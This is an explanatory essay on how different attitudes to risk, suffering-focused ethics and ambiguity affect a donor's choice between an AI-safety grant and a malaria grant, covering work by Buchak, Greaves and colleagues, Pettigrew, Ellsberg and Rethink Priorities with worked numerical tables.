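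Gloor argues that, on a downside-focused view, preventing extinction from pandemics or nuclear war is unpromising and may even be harmful, because it makes humanity more likely to settle space and take suffering there. AI is different because a hostile AI might settle space itself. Gloor therefore thinks AI safety work is probably good on these views too, especially if it guards against the worst mistakes. Gloor also says people with such views shouldn't try to make extinction more likely, because most people want humanity to continue, the downside-focused view may be wrong, and people who hold it can achieve more by cooperating with those who don't, as can the others.

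Knutsson reaches a similar practical conclusion without relying on a general theory such as utilitarianism. He calls a disaster that strikes one individual, such as a serious illness, a personal disaster. He counts the deaths in an extinction as personal disasters and considers ten billion of them worse than ten million, but he doesn't think it is a further disaster that nobody lives afterwards or that the planet is lifeless.

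Knutsson's main argument is about imposing risks. It is acceptable to endanger pedestrians slightly by driving a little too fast to get an injured stranger to hospital, but not to endanger them to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls the second kind of gain a pure benefit, because it doesn't reduce anything bad, and he thinks that filling the universe with happy people would be a pure benefit too. The people who would suffer if the project went wrong haven't agreed to the risk, and they aren't the ones who would be happy if it went right. He concludes that we should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that don't also raise the risk of large-scale severe suffering.

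In the worked case, the AI grant's 8,000 expected deaths averted at a 10 percent risk still count, because saving people who already exist reduces something bad. But the grant also has to meet Knutsson's condition about suffering. The poverty grant isn't entirely safe on his account either. People whose lives we save may harm others or have children who suffer, so he points to treating chronic pain and preventing non-lethal crime as less risky ways to help. This is a weakness in the argument, because most people wouldn't accept so much caution that a child's recovery from malaria becomes a concern because of what her descendants may go through.

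### Can good lives outweigh bad ones?

Classical utilitarians think happiness can outweigh suffering. On their view, as Sotala and Gloor explain, 10²⁰ happy lives are as good as 10²⁰ miserable lives are bad, so a future with some terrible suffering can be well worth having if it contains enough happiness. They would still want to prevent the suffering, but they wouldn't give up the whole future to do it.

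Many people find this too easy on the suffering. They accept what philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, which holds that adding a miserable life makes the world worse while adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. That seems to favour extinction, because any long future will contain some misery and its happy lives count for nothing. Mogensen argues that it doesn't follow, using three worlds:

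| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World 2 differs from World 1 only by adding two lives worth living, so according to the asymmetry, World 1 isn't better than World 2. World 3 seems better than World 2, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If World 1 were better than World 3, it would also have to be better than World 2, which the asymmetry rules out. World 1 therefore isn't better than World 3, even though World 3 adds a miserable life. So happy lives can cancel out a miserable one even if they don't make the world better themselves.

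Someone who follows maximin will reject the step from World 2 to World 3, because the lowest life falls from 1 to −1. The two sides disagree about whether a gain to one person can make up for another person falling below zero. If it never can, the argument for extinction stands, but if it can, a little misery isn't enough to make the future worse than extinction. Mogensen's reasoning is less helpful to optimists than it looks, since neutral lives can cancel out good things as well as bad ones. People who accept the asymmetry may find it hard to show that survival is better than extinction, even if every future life is happy.

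### Which imagined futures to admit

Knutsson asks readers to imagine a world as terrible as possible, where the innocent victims beg to die, and then one that is slightly less terrible. But we can also make any scenario worse by adding another victim or another day of pain. If there is no limit, there is no worst outcome for maximin to compare, so anyone who uses it needs a rule for which scenarios to include.

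| Admit a scenario if | What this excludes |
|---|---|
| Its probability is above a fixed floor | Very unlikely horrors, including real ones that we underestimate |
| Something similar has already caused mass suffering | Dangers of a wholly new kind |
| Current science suggests that it could happen | Religious hells, but few science-fiction ones |
| We could do something to prevent it | Suffering in places we can never reach |

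Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* notes that any probability floor looks arbitrary, whether it is one in a million or one in a trillion. Which scenarios a floor excludes also depends on how finely we divide them. If there were 1,000 independent routes to extreme suffering, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, a floor of 1 in 10,000 would exclude them all, although the chance that at least one happens is about 1 percent. The floor should therefore apply to the total probability of each category. It should also apply to the chance of a benefit. At the stipulated 10 percent risk, the AI grant has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, so a donor who ignores all chances that small has no reason left to make the grant.

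A floor causes a further problem for maximin. The verdict depends only on the worst scenario above the floor, so lowering the floor includes a worse one and may change the verdict, even though nobody has learned anything new about the world.

Considering only outcomes that have a precedent avoids made-up probabilities. Slavery, war and factory farming have all caused suffering on a huge scale, and it is easy to see how technology could enlarge them. But Baumann points out that medieval scholars could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb, and that the s-risks we can describe may be a small part of the total. Considering any outcome consistent with science would include more of them. The 2017 talk uses this standard to distinguish s-risks from Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because hell would be so terrible, however unlikely it is. The distinction is fair, but science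 rules out few of the kinds of minds that people might one day build.

Baumann also suggests setting aside suffering that we can't influence. This removes some dangers that would otherwise give every option the same worst result, but it doesn't limit how bad the remaining scenarios can get.

The most workable approach for a donor is probably to consider a worst-case outcome only if its mechanism has a precedent and its whole category can be given a rough probability, and to set both requirements before checking which grant they favour. The same test has to apply to each grant. Someone who considers a story in which neglecting AI safety leads to a trillion tortured minds, because nobody can rule it out, must also consider one in which a child saved from malaria becomes the dictator who tortures them.

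## Giving bad outcomes extra weight without looking only at the worst

Maximin considers only the worst possible outcome of each option, so its verdict can change whenever someone introduces a worse scenario. A cautious donor can avoid this by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them, while still counting the good ones. The philosopher Lara Buchak set out the best-known rule of this kind, risk-weighted expected utility, in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*.

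### Buchak's formula

To apply the rule, list an option's possible results from worst to best: *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on up to *u*ₙ. Start from the worst, then add each improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well:

*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

Here *p*₂ is the probability of getting *u*₂ or better, *p*₃ the probability of getting *u*₃ or better, and so on. The function *r* turns each probability into a weight and expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. A probability of 0 gets a weight of 0, a probability of 1 gets a weight of 1, and the weight never falls as the probability rises.

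The farmer choosing between millet and maize has a four in five chance of good rain. Maize yields 1 in a drought and 20 with good rain, and millet yields 4 in a drought and 5 with good rain. The value of maize is therefore 1 + *r*(0.8) × 19, and that of millet is 4 + *r*(0.8) × 1.

| Risk function | Millet | Maize |
|---|---|---|
| *r*(*p*) = *p* | 4.8 | 16.2 |
| *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| *r*(*p*) = 0 unless *p* = 1 | 4 | 1 |

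The first row is expected utility and the last is maximin. The functions between them, such as *p*², *p*³ and *p*¹⁰, come closer to maximin as the exponent grows. The farmer who squares probabilities still plants maize here, but would switch to millet if the chance of good rain fell below 41 percent. A farmer who maximizes expected utility would switch only below 17 percent.

Buchak's theory also explains the Allais paradox, a pattern of preferences that expected utility can't explain. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 11 percent of the utility of $1 million is more than 10 percent of the utility of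 $5 million, and the second implies the reverse. A defender of expected utility can answer that people who give up a certain million and get nothing also feel regret, which belongs in the utilities. Buchak's theory instead allows people to care about certainty itself.

### One grant, two very different values

To use the rule, a donor in the worked case has to decide which results to list. Suppose the donor lists the ways the world could go, measured by how many of the 8 billion people survive. At the assumed risk of 10 percent, the AI grant raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.900001. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the weight on survival rises from 0.81 to about 0.8100018. Multiplying the increase by 8 billion gives about 14,400, so the grant is worth as much as saving 14,400 people for certain.

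Now suppose we measure each result by the difference the grant makes. The grant has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people and otherwise saves nobody. Squaring that chance gives one in a trillion, and multiplying by 8 billion gives a weighted value of 0.008 lives.

| Rule, at the stipulated 10 percent risk | AI grant | Poverty grant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 8,000 lives | 2,000 lives |
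| *p*², applied to how the world goes | 14,400 lives | 2,000 lives |
| *p*², applied to the donor's own difference | 0.008 of a life | 2,000 lives |

The table counts the poverty grant's 2,000 lives as saved even if a catastrophe follows. If they counted only when no catastrophe followed, their value in the second row would be 1,620.

A donor who is risk-averse about the world therefore has a stronger reason to make the AI grant than one who maximizes expected utility. The break-even risk falls from 2.5 percent to about 1.3 percent. The grant still loses at the bottom of the stipulated range, a risk of 1 percent, where it is worth only 1,584 lives.

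Difference-making risk aversion is aversion to the chance that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm. Even a little of it reverses the choice. With an exponent just above 1.1 instead of 2, the AI grant is worth less than the poverty grant. A person with that exponent would still value a 50% chance of saving 100 lives as much as saving about 47 for certain, which hardly anyone would call timid. One-in-a-million chances are so small that even a slightly curved risk function removes most of their value.

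### Greaves and colleagues on benevolence

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) reports that many people who want to do the most good choose poverty relief over extinction work and attribute the choice to risk aversion. This explanation works only if they are averse to risk about how much difference they themselves make. The paper argues that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, which it defines as preferring one option to another exactly when the first is better.

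The conflict is easiest to see without probabilities. Jon hears of a landslide and can help with the rescue. If it is mild, he will save two people and one will die. If it is severe, he will save six and 14 will die. Someone who wanted above all to make a big difference would hope for the severe landslide. That hope does no harm because Jon can't choose the landslide, but the same attitude can lead to bad choices under uncertainty.

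Suppose a coin toss will determine how good the world is, and a donor can do nothing or choose A or B. The table uses the paper's example, with B "sweetened" by 19.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if the donor does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World if the donor chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| World if the donor chooses B | 10 | 39 |

Option A leaves the world at 10 or 20, and B leaves it at 10 or 39, with equal chances in each case. B is better for the world. It stochastically dominates A, meaning it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some. But A always makes a difference of 10, while B makes a difference of 0 or 39. A donor who squares probabilities values these differences at 10 for A and 39/4 = 9.75 for B, and so chooses A.

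It's hard to see how someone who cares only about the world could defend that choice. But preferring the poverty grant doesn't by itself violate stochastic dominance, because neither grant dominates the other. The AI grant gives humanity a better chance of surviving, while the poverty grant gives slightly better results whether or not humanity survives. The example shows that difference-making risk aversion is a bad general guide for a benevolent person, though it doesn't show that every choice it recommends is wrong.

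Uncertainty about the rest of the world may narrow this gap. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) argues that when people are uncertain enough about the background value of their options, stochastic dominance recovers much of what expected-value reasoning recommends, while avoiding some of the extreme results that come from tiny chances of enormous gains. So a donor who rejected expected utility but respected dominance might still have to accept some long shots. Whether they would have to accept a one-in-a-million chance depends on how wide the background uncertainty is.

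The second argument in *On the desire to make a difference* is about groups. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing, say, 0.9 of a life. The risky one has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one will succeed. If Rio and Renzo both square probabilities, they each value the safe project at 1.1 and the risky one at 1, so both choose the safe one. Together they achieve the equivalent of saving 2.2 lives, although two risky projects would have saved four for certain.

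Greaves and colleagues admit that two people who care only about the world can also produce a result that is worse in every state, if one is more risk-averse than the other. That makes the argument from groups weaker than the argument from dominance. Greaves and colleagues reply that two such people could agree on an attitude to risk and still care only about the world, whereas Rio and Renzo end up with the worse result because they care about their own part in what happens.

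The 100,000 donors whose AI grants would together remove the stipulated 10 percent risk face a similar puzzle. Valued one grant at a time by the squaring rule, their work is worth 100,000 × 0.008 = 800 lives. Valued as the difference they make together, a 10 percent chance of saving 8 billion people, it is worth 80 million. Nothing about the world differs between the two calculations. (The same trillion dollars would save 200 million people from malaria, so this group would still fund nets. A group that applied the squaring rule to how the world goes would value removing the risk at 1.52 billion lives and would fund AI safety.)

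### What can be said for wanting to make a difference

Donors may want their lives to be meaningful. One who saves hundreds of children has done something significant, while one who funds AI safety will almost certainly make no difference. Greaves and colleagues find this motive understandable but doubt that it is coherent. If a life is meaningful because it is benevolent, acting against benevolence doesn't make it more meaningful. A donor could answer that meaning has other sources, such as loyalty or compassion, and Greaves and colleagues allow that these may matter too. But that donor should no longer describe the choice as the one that does the most good.

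A more practical defense of preferring likely successes is that donors usually know more about their own effect than about the state of the whole world. Someone who funds bed nets can estimate fairly well how many children they protect, but nobody can say how good the next thousand years will be. On this view, preferring likely successes is a rule of thumb that tends to lead to good results. It also protects donors from fundraisers, who can always promise a larger benefit when nobody can check the chance of achieving it.

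This is the best defense available because it doesn't ask anyone to value their own role for its own sake, but it supports less than it seems to. If a donor doubts that the AI grant has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the natural response is to lower the estimate. That chance is stipulated in the worked case, so there is no estimate to doubt, yet difference-making risk aversion still cuts the grant's value from 8,000 lives to 0.008.

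### Pettigrew's argument about hastening extinction

Risk aversion about the world favored the AI grant because extinction was the worst outcome on the list. That result can change if the list includes a long future of extreme suffering, the s-risk of the previous section. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a donor who can leave things as they are, give to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works toward a peaceful, painless end to humanity. There are four possible futures, and the long ones have 10 billion people alive at a time for a billion years. One unit of value is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

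| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99 percent |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the probabilities of the other three outcomes in proportion. The Quiet End Foundation does the opposite. Expected utility favors the Happy Future Fund, because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one and exactly as good as the miserable one is bad. A donation to the fund adds about a billion units of expected utility. Saving 100 small children would add only about 7,000 years of life, at a lower level of happiness.

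With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the happy future, as the best result, gets a weight of 1 in 100,000 squared, or 1 in 10 billion. The miserable future is the worst result, so its weight is 1 minus the square of the probability of avoiding it, which is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)², or about 1 in 5 million. The miserable future now gets about 2,000 times as much weight as the happy one. Making extinction less likely makes both futures more likely, so the Happy Future Fund does worse than doing nothing, and the Quiet End Foundation does better.

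Pettigrew gets the same ranking with any exponent of about 1.5 or above, so squaring isn't necessary. Someone with an exponent of 1.5 would value a 50 percent chance of seeing 100 new species of bird as much as seeing about 35 for certain, which seems moderate. The ranking also stays the same whatever the probability of extinction, and under large changes in how much a donation affects that probability.

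The argument is much more sensitive to the probability of the miserable future. If a donor squares probabilities and the other figures stay nearly the same, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice once that probability falls below about 1 in 100 million, a tenth of the assumed figure. This is because the mediocre future, though worth far less than the extremes, is so likely that squaring hardly reduces its weight. Nobody can estimate the chance of a billion years of misery to within a factor of ten, so an actual donor can't use the argument to decide what to do.

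The assumption that the worst future is exactly as bad as the best is good also matters. With an exponent of 1.5, the result would flip if art, science and other achievements made the happy future 2.5 times as valuable without making the miserable one worse. With an exponent of 1.6, even making the happy future eight times as valuable wouldn't be enough. The Happy Future Fund can also become the better choice by spending some of its money on making the future better rather than longer, but the improvement would have to be very large for a donor who squares probabilities.

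Pettigrew then argues that even people who aren't risk-averse should choose as if they were. In his example, eight roped climbers reach a dangerous stretch, and their leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to go on. Five would go on and three would rather turn back. It seems she should turn back, which suggests that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, everyone would have a reason to support the Quiet End Foundation.

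Pettigrew doesn't recommend this. He writes that he doesn't know what conclusion to draw, and he offers the argument as a challenge to longtermists who combine a theory of value with a decision rule and accept whatever conclusion follows. They can reject his decision rule, his way of adding up value, or the assumption that morality requires maximizing anything.

### Replies about risk and consent

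Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give the most practical reply. Even if avoiding the miserable future matters most, a donor could make it less likely without causing extinction, by working against permanent dictatorship, war or factory farming. This would move probability from the miserable future to the better ones. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, that is better than extinction on any attitude to risk. They add that nobody is likely to bring about a quiet end. Some people will always want children, so a serious attempt would probably need war, engineered disease or dangerous AI, and each of these could make a miserable future more likely. This reply defeats the case for causing extinction but doesn't restore the usual case for preventing it, since a very risk-averse donor might still prefer not to work on prevention.

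They also explain the climbers' case differently. The leader should turn back because going on risks serious harm to people who haven't agreed to it, not because she has to average the climbers' attitudes to risk. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who consents, even without knowing how cautious that patient usually is.

Future people raise a further problem, because our choices affect which attitudes they will have. Suppose a woman can have a child in her twenties who may be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up to be cautious. Or she can wait until her thirties and have a different child, who is sure to be merely satisfied and will grow up to love risk. The first child's attitude would favor waiting and the second child's would favor the gamble, so whichever child she has, the rule implies that she should have made the other choice.

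Mogensen (2022) argues in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk even when we know exactly who will exist. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Each squares the probability of the better outcome, so each values the toss at 11 × (1/2)² = 2.75 and would refuse it. Pettigrew's method instead applies the group's caution to total welfare, which would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin lands, so it accepts a gamble that both people reject.

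Pettigrew replies to a similar example that anyone who wants the highest total must accept a guaranteed increase. That is right, but Mogensen's objection is to justifying the choice by appealing to respect for the two people's caution, not to the choice itself. The alternative is to work out each person's prospects first and then combine them, but this doesn't work for people who may never exist, since there is no level of welfare to assign them in the cases where they don't exist.

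### Snowden and Buchak on taking risks for others

A more general reply would also apply to risk-averse donors who haven't considered the possibility of a billion years of misery. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) distinguishes choices that affect oneself from choices that affect others. Snowden argues that when the uncertain outcomes concern other people's welfare, we should reject risk aversion and maximize expected welfare.

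An example helps show why this is plausible. A hundred people are trapped in a mine. One plan will certainly rescue 49 of them, but nobody knows which 49. Another has a 50 percent chance of rescuing everyone and otherwise rescues no one. A risk-averse rescuer may prefer the first plan because it is certain to save some people, but it gives each miner a 49 percent chance of rescue instead of 50. Every miner who wants to live would choose the second plan, however cautious they are, because each will either be rescued or not, and a higher chance of rescue is always better.

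This argument covers only part of the choice between the two grants. At the stipulated 10 percent risk, the AI grant gives most people alive a better chance of survival than the poverty grant does, but not the children whom the poverty grant would save. Those children could reasonably object to the AI grant without being risk-averse.

Buchak thinks we are often required to be cautious on behalf of others. In one of her examples, an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice leaves moderate pain at worst. If we don't know how this person feels about risk, she thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Many people will agree, but they may do so because they think intense pain is much worse than moderate pain, and expected utility could then recommend ice too. Buchak (2026) argued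 in a July talk that choosing risks for one person is closely connected with distributing benefits and burdens among several. If so, someone who gives priority to the worse off has a reason to be cautious for others, and Snowden's view will appeal mainly to people who already accept Harsanyi's.

### Rethink Priorities' model

In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy estimates how much different attitudes to risk would change the value of real kinds of projects, including malaria nets, road safety laws, campaigns for hens and shrimp, and two kinds of work on existential risk. The riskier kind of existential risk work has larger expected effects than the safer kind, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Because nobody knows how long the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would last, Duffy models both 100 to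 1,000 years and 10,000 to 100,000 years.

The table gives each project a score per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value, a score of 1 means at least 10, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units vary between rows, so only scores in the same row are easy to compare.

| Attitude to risk | Malaria nets | Safer, short benefit | Riskier, short benefit | Safer, long benefit | Riskier, long benefit |
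|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Avoiding the worst states of the world | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| The same, with strong aversion to unknown probabilities | 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | −4 |
| Difference-making, weighted by rank | 1 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −5 |
| Difference-making, weighted by size of stakes | 1 | 0 | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Expected difference, mild aversion to unknown probabilities | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
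| Expected difference, strong aversion to unknown probabilities | 1 | 2 | −3 | 4 | −5 |

The second row uses Buchak's rule for the state of the world, and the fourth applies a version of it to the donor's own difference. The fifth gives harmful results extra weight according to their size rather than their rank. The last two rows treat a reduction in risk as valuable in itself, so a project can have value even if it isn't the one that prevents a catastrophe.

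As in the worked case, what a donor is risk-averse about matters more than whether they are risk-averse at all. Donors who want to avoid the worst states of the world should still prefer most of the existential-risk projects to nets, while donors with moderate difference-making risk aversion should prefer nets to all of them. The model's negative scores come from the possibility of doing harm. The worked case leaves this out, because its AI grant can fail but can't make a catastrophe more likely.

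Rethink Priorities also describes the attitude with a simple choice. Suppose you can save 10 people for certain or take a chance of saving 1,000. Under expected utility you would take the chance if it were above 1 percent. If you would insist on at least 3 percent, the fourth row's method rejects every existential-risk project in the model. (Someone who squares probabilities would insist on 10 percent.)

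Comparing the safer and riskier projects may be more useful to a donor than comparing causes. If the donor values reductions in risk but strongly dislikes unknown probabilities, the safer project with a long benefit keeps its score of 4, while the riskier one drops from 5 to −5. Global health programs also differ in risk. A campaign for a road safety law, with about a 24 percent chance of success, has roughly the same expected value as malaria nets, but low to moderate difference-making aversion cuts its value relative to nets by at least half. Campaigns to get hens out of cages were the most robust choice in the model, ahead of both AI and malaria projects, though this result relies on estimates of how much hens can suffer.

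Duffy acknowledges that these scores rest on many guesses. The model considers a single small donation, so it leaves out diminishing returns and the combined effect of many donors. It also omits side effects and futures of extreme suffering, which could reverse the second row for the reason Pettigrew gives. The assumed length of the benefit changes the expected value of an existential-risk project by about a factor of 100, as much as many of the attitudes to risk do. The scores show how a verdict depends on its assumptions, but they are poor evidence about any particular charity.

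### Finding out which attitude is at work

A donor who says that AI safety is "too risky" could mean several things, and a few changes to the case can tell them apart. First, suppose the grant always lowers the risk by one in a million, but the risk starts at different levels, two of them outside the stipulated range.

| Risk before the grant | Expected utility | *p*², how the world goes | *p*², own difference |
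|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 16,000 | 0.008 |
| 10 percent | 8,000 | 14,400 | 0.008 |
| 90 percent | 8,000 | 1,600 | 0.008 |

Someone who is risk-averse about how the world turns out will pay more to remove the last one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe than to make a near-certain catastrophe slightly less likely. Someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make will find all three equally unappealing, because the money will almost certainly achieve nothing in any of them.

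The donor can also imagine that 99,999 others have agreed to make the AI grant if the donor joins them, and that none of them will otherwise. Joining would then remove the whole stipulated risk. If this makes AI safety attractive, the reason could be that the chance of success is now 10 percent or that the group would achieve much more per dollar. The donor can separate the two by supposing instead that the others will give regardless of what the donor does. The donor's own grant again has a one-in-a-million chance of mattering, although the group's work is the same. A donor who is keen to join in the first case but refuses in the second cares about making the difference personally.

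Next, suppose a perfectly reliable source confirmed that the AI grant had exactly a one-in-a-million chance of success. If the donor were no longer reluctant, their objection was to the uncertainty of the estimate, not the size of the chance. If they were still reluctant, they could consider the road safety campaign, which has only a one-in-four chance of success, but whose odds are much easier to judge. A donor who would happily fund that campaign can tolerate a high chance of failure. They must then object to the AI grant because its odds are so extreme, or for a reason other than risk, such as a belief that the poor have a stronger claim.

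## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Some donors hold back from the AI grant only because nobody they trust can vouch for its one-in-a-million chance. In the worked case, the stipulated estimates of the risk run from 1 to 20 percent, and any single number from that range, even the middle one, may feel made up. Decision theorists call this kind of situation ambiguous. It lies between ordinary risk, where people know the probabilities, and complete ignorance, where they know nothing about them.

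### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and you win $100 if your bet covers its color. You choose one bet from each pair:

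| Pair | Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 1/3 |
| First | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Second | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Second | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people bet on red in the first pair and on black or yellow in the second. The first choice makes sense if red is more likely than black, but the second makes sense if black is more likely than red, since yellow wins under both bets in that pair. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, so these people aren't maximizing expected utility.

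Ellsberg presented such choices to leading decision theorists and gave them time to reconsider. Some changed their answers once they saw the conflict with Leonard Savage's axioms, but others, including Savage himself, did not. Their preference for known probabilities over unknown ones is now called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg didn't think reason required it, and he considered the minority who preferred the unknown odds just as reasonable.

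The statistician Howard Raiffa replied by adding a coin toss to the bets. Suppose you get the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on black or yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the color of the ball, exactly one side of the coin wins, so your chance is one half. The same is true if you use the coin to pick between the two bets that most people reject. The two combinations are therefore equivalent, although most people prefer each bet in the first to the matching bet in the second. Ellsberg answered that adding a coin creates a different choice, about which people may feel differently. That is a fair answer, but it means we can't judge bets with unknown odds one at a time.

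### Three rules for a range of estimates

A donor who can't settle on one probability can keep the whole range and apply a rule to it.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed **maxmin expected utility** in 1989. The chooser calculates each option's expected value under every probability estimate in the range, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Unlike ordinary maximin, this rule uses probabilities, but each option is evaluated with the estimate least favorable to it.

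**Alpha-maximin** mixes the lowest and highest expected values:

*α* × lowest + (1 − *α*) × highest

The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the rule becomes maxmin expected utility, and anything above one half expresses ambiguity aversion. (Some writers attach *α* to the highest value instead.)

**Minimax regret**, which Savage proposed in 1951, is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret across the estimates is smallest. An option's regret under an estimate is how far it falls short of the best option under that estimate.

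Maxmin expected utility predicts the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. In the first pair of bets, it values red at $33 and black at nothing. In the second, it values black or yellow at $67 and red or yellow at $33. Minimax regret ranks the bets in each pair equally. If all 60 unknown balls are black, you would win $33 less on average by betting on red than on black, and if none are, you would win $33 less by betting on black. So a donor who dislikes unknown odds shouldn't assume that minimax regret will reflect that dislike.

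### The least favorable estimate

When a donor applies maxmin expected utility to the worked case, the verdict depends on what the donor takes the expected values to measure.

Suppose the payoffs measure how the world goes. With neither grant, expected deaths from a catastrophe are 80 million if the risk is 1 percent and 1.6 billion if it is 20 percent. The least favorable estimate for both grants is therefore 20 percent. At that estimate, the AI grant averts 16,000 deaths and the poverty grant 2,000, so the donor makes the AI grant.

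Now suppose the measure is the difference the donor makes. The poverty grant averts 2,000 deaths under every estimate. The AI grant averts the fewest deaths, 800, when the risk is 1 percent, so the donor makes the poverty grant. The two measures lead to different choices because a high risk is bad for the world but makes safety work more valuable. The same disagreement appeared with difference-making risk aversion, but it was far more extreme.

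The AI grant wins on the first measure only because its effect is stipulated. If the effect were also unknown, and might be as small as one part in a million of the risk, the least favorable case would combine a 20 percent risk with that effect. The AI grant would then avert 1,600 deaths, and the poverty grant would win on both measures. Uncertainty about the size of the risk can favor the AI grant, but many donors' doubts are probably about whether the money would help, which counts against it.

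Alpha-maximin is much kinder to the AI grant. Measured by the difference made, the grant is worth

*α* × 800 + (1 − *α*) × 16,000,

and this falls below 2,000 only when *α* is above about 0.92. With equal weights the grant is worth 8,400 deaths averted, and with three quarters of the weight on the lowest estimate it is still worth 4,600. Someone with an *α* of 0.92 would be very cautious about Ellsberg's urn. They would trade the bet on black, which might have a two-in-three chance of winning, for a known chance of just over 5 percent.

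Ellsberg's own rule for such cases takes a weighted average of an option's lowest value and its value under the chooser's best estimate, giving the best estimate more weight the more the chooser trusts it. If the best estimate is the middle one, 10 percent, the AI grant is worth 8,000 on that estimate and 800 at the lowest. Even a donor with little trust in the best estimate would therefore make the AI grant, as long as they gave that estimate more than one sixth of the weight.

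*Better difference-making views* raises another objection to risk aversion about the difference one makes, and extends it in part to ambiguity aversion. Almost anything we do could have bad side effects that nobody can rule out, so a donor who fears making things worse may end up doing nothing. If the donor allows an estimate on which saving 2,000 people does more harm than good, the poverty grant's lowest value also falls below zero, and keeping the money in the bank beats both grants.

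### Regret across the estimates

A donor who uses minimax regret needn't choose between the two measures. The donor compares grants only under the same estimate, so the state of the rest of the world cancels out. The next table uses the stipulated figures.

| Risk | AI grant averts | Poverty grant averts | Regret, AI grant | Regret, poverty grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0 |
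| 10% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| 20% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 14,000 |

The largest regret is 14,000 for the poverty grant and 1,200 for the AI grant, so the donor makes the AI grant. With only two options, the rule selects the same grant as maximizing expected utility at the midpoint of the range, 10.5 percent. With the lowest estimate still at 1 percent, the donor would choose the poverty grant only if the highest were below 4 percent.

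The table leaves out the possibility that the AI grant does harm. Suppose it might raise the risk by as much as it could lower it, one part in 100,000, by helping a company build a dangerous system sooner. At a risk of 20 percent, it could then cause 16,000 expected deaths, while the poverty grant would have averted 2,000. The AI grant's largest regret rises to 18,000 while the poverty grant's stays at 14,000, so the rule now favors the poverty grant.

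The choice reverses even if the donor is 99 percent sure that the research helps, because minimax regret depends only on how large the harm could be, not on how likely each estimate is to be right. It would still favor the AI grant if the grant's greatest possible harm were less than three quarters of its greatest possible benefit.

### Adding one state

A donor can also calculate regret for each state of the world without using probabilities. The first three rows below are the states used earlier for outcome maximin, and the fourth is new.

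| State | Regret, AI grant | Regret, poverty grant |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe under either grant | 2,000 | 0 |
| Catastrophe that only the AI grant averts | 0 | 7,999,998,000 |
| Catastrophe under either grant | 2,000 | 0 |
| Catastrophe that the AI grant causes | 8,000,000,000 | 0 |

On the first three rows, the AI grant does far better when judged by regret. A donor who made the poverty grant might find that the AI grant would have saved nearly everybody, while a donor who made the AI grant can regret at most 2,000 deaths. Outcome maximin favored the poverty grant on the same three rows.

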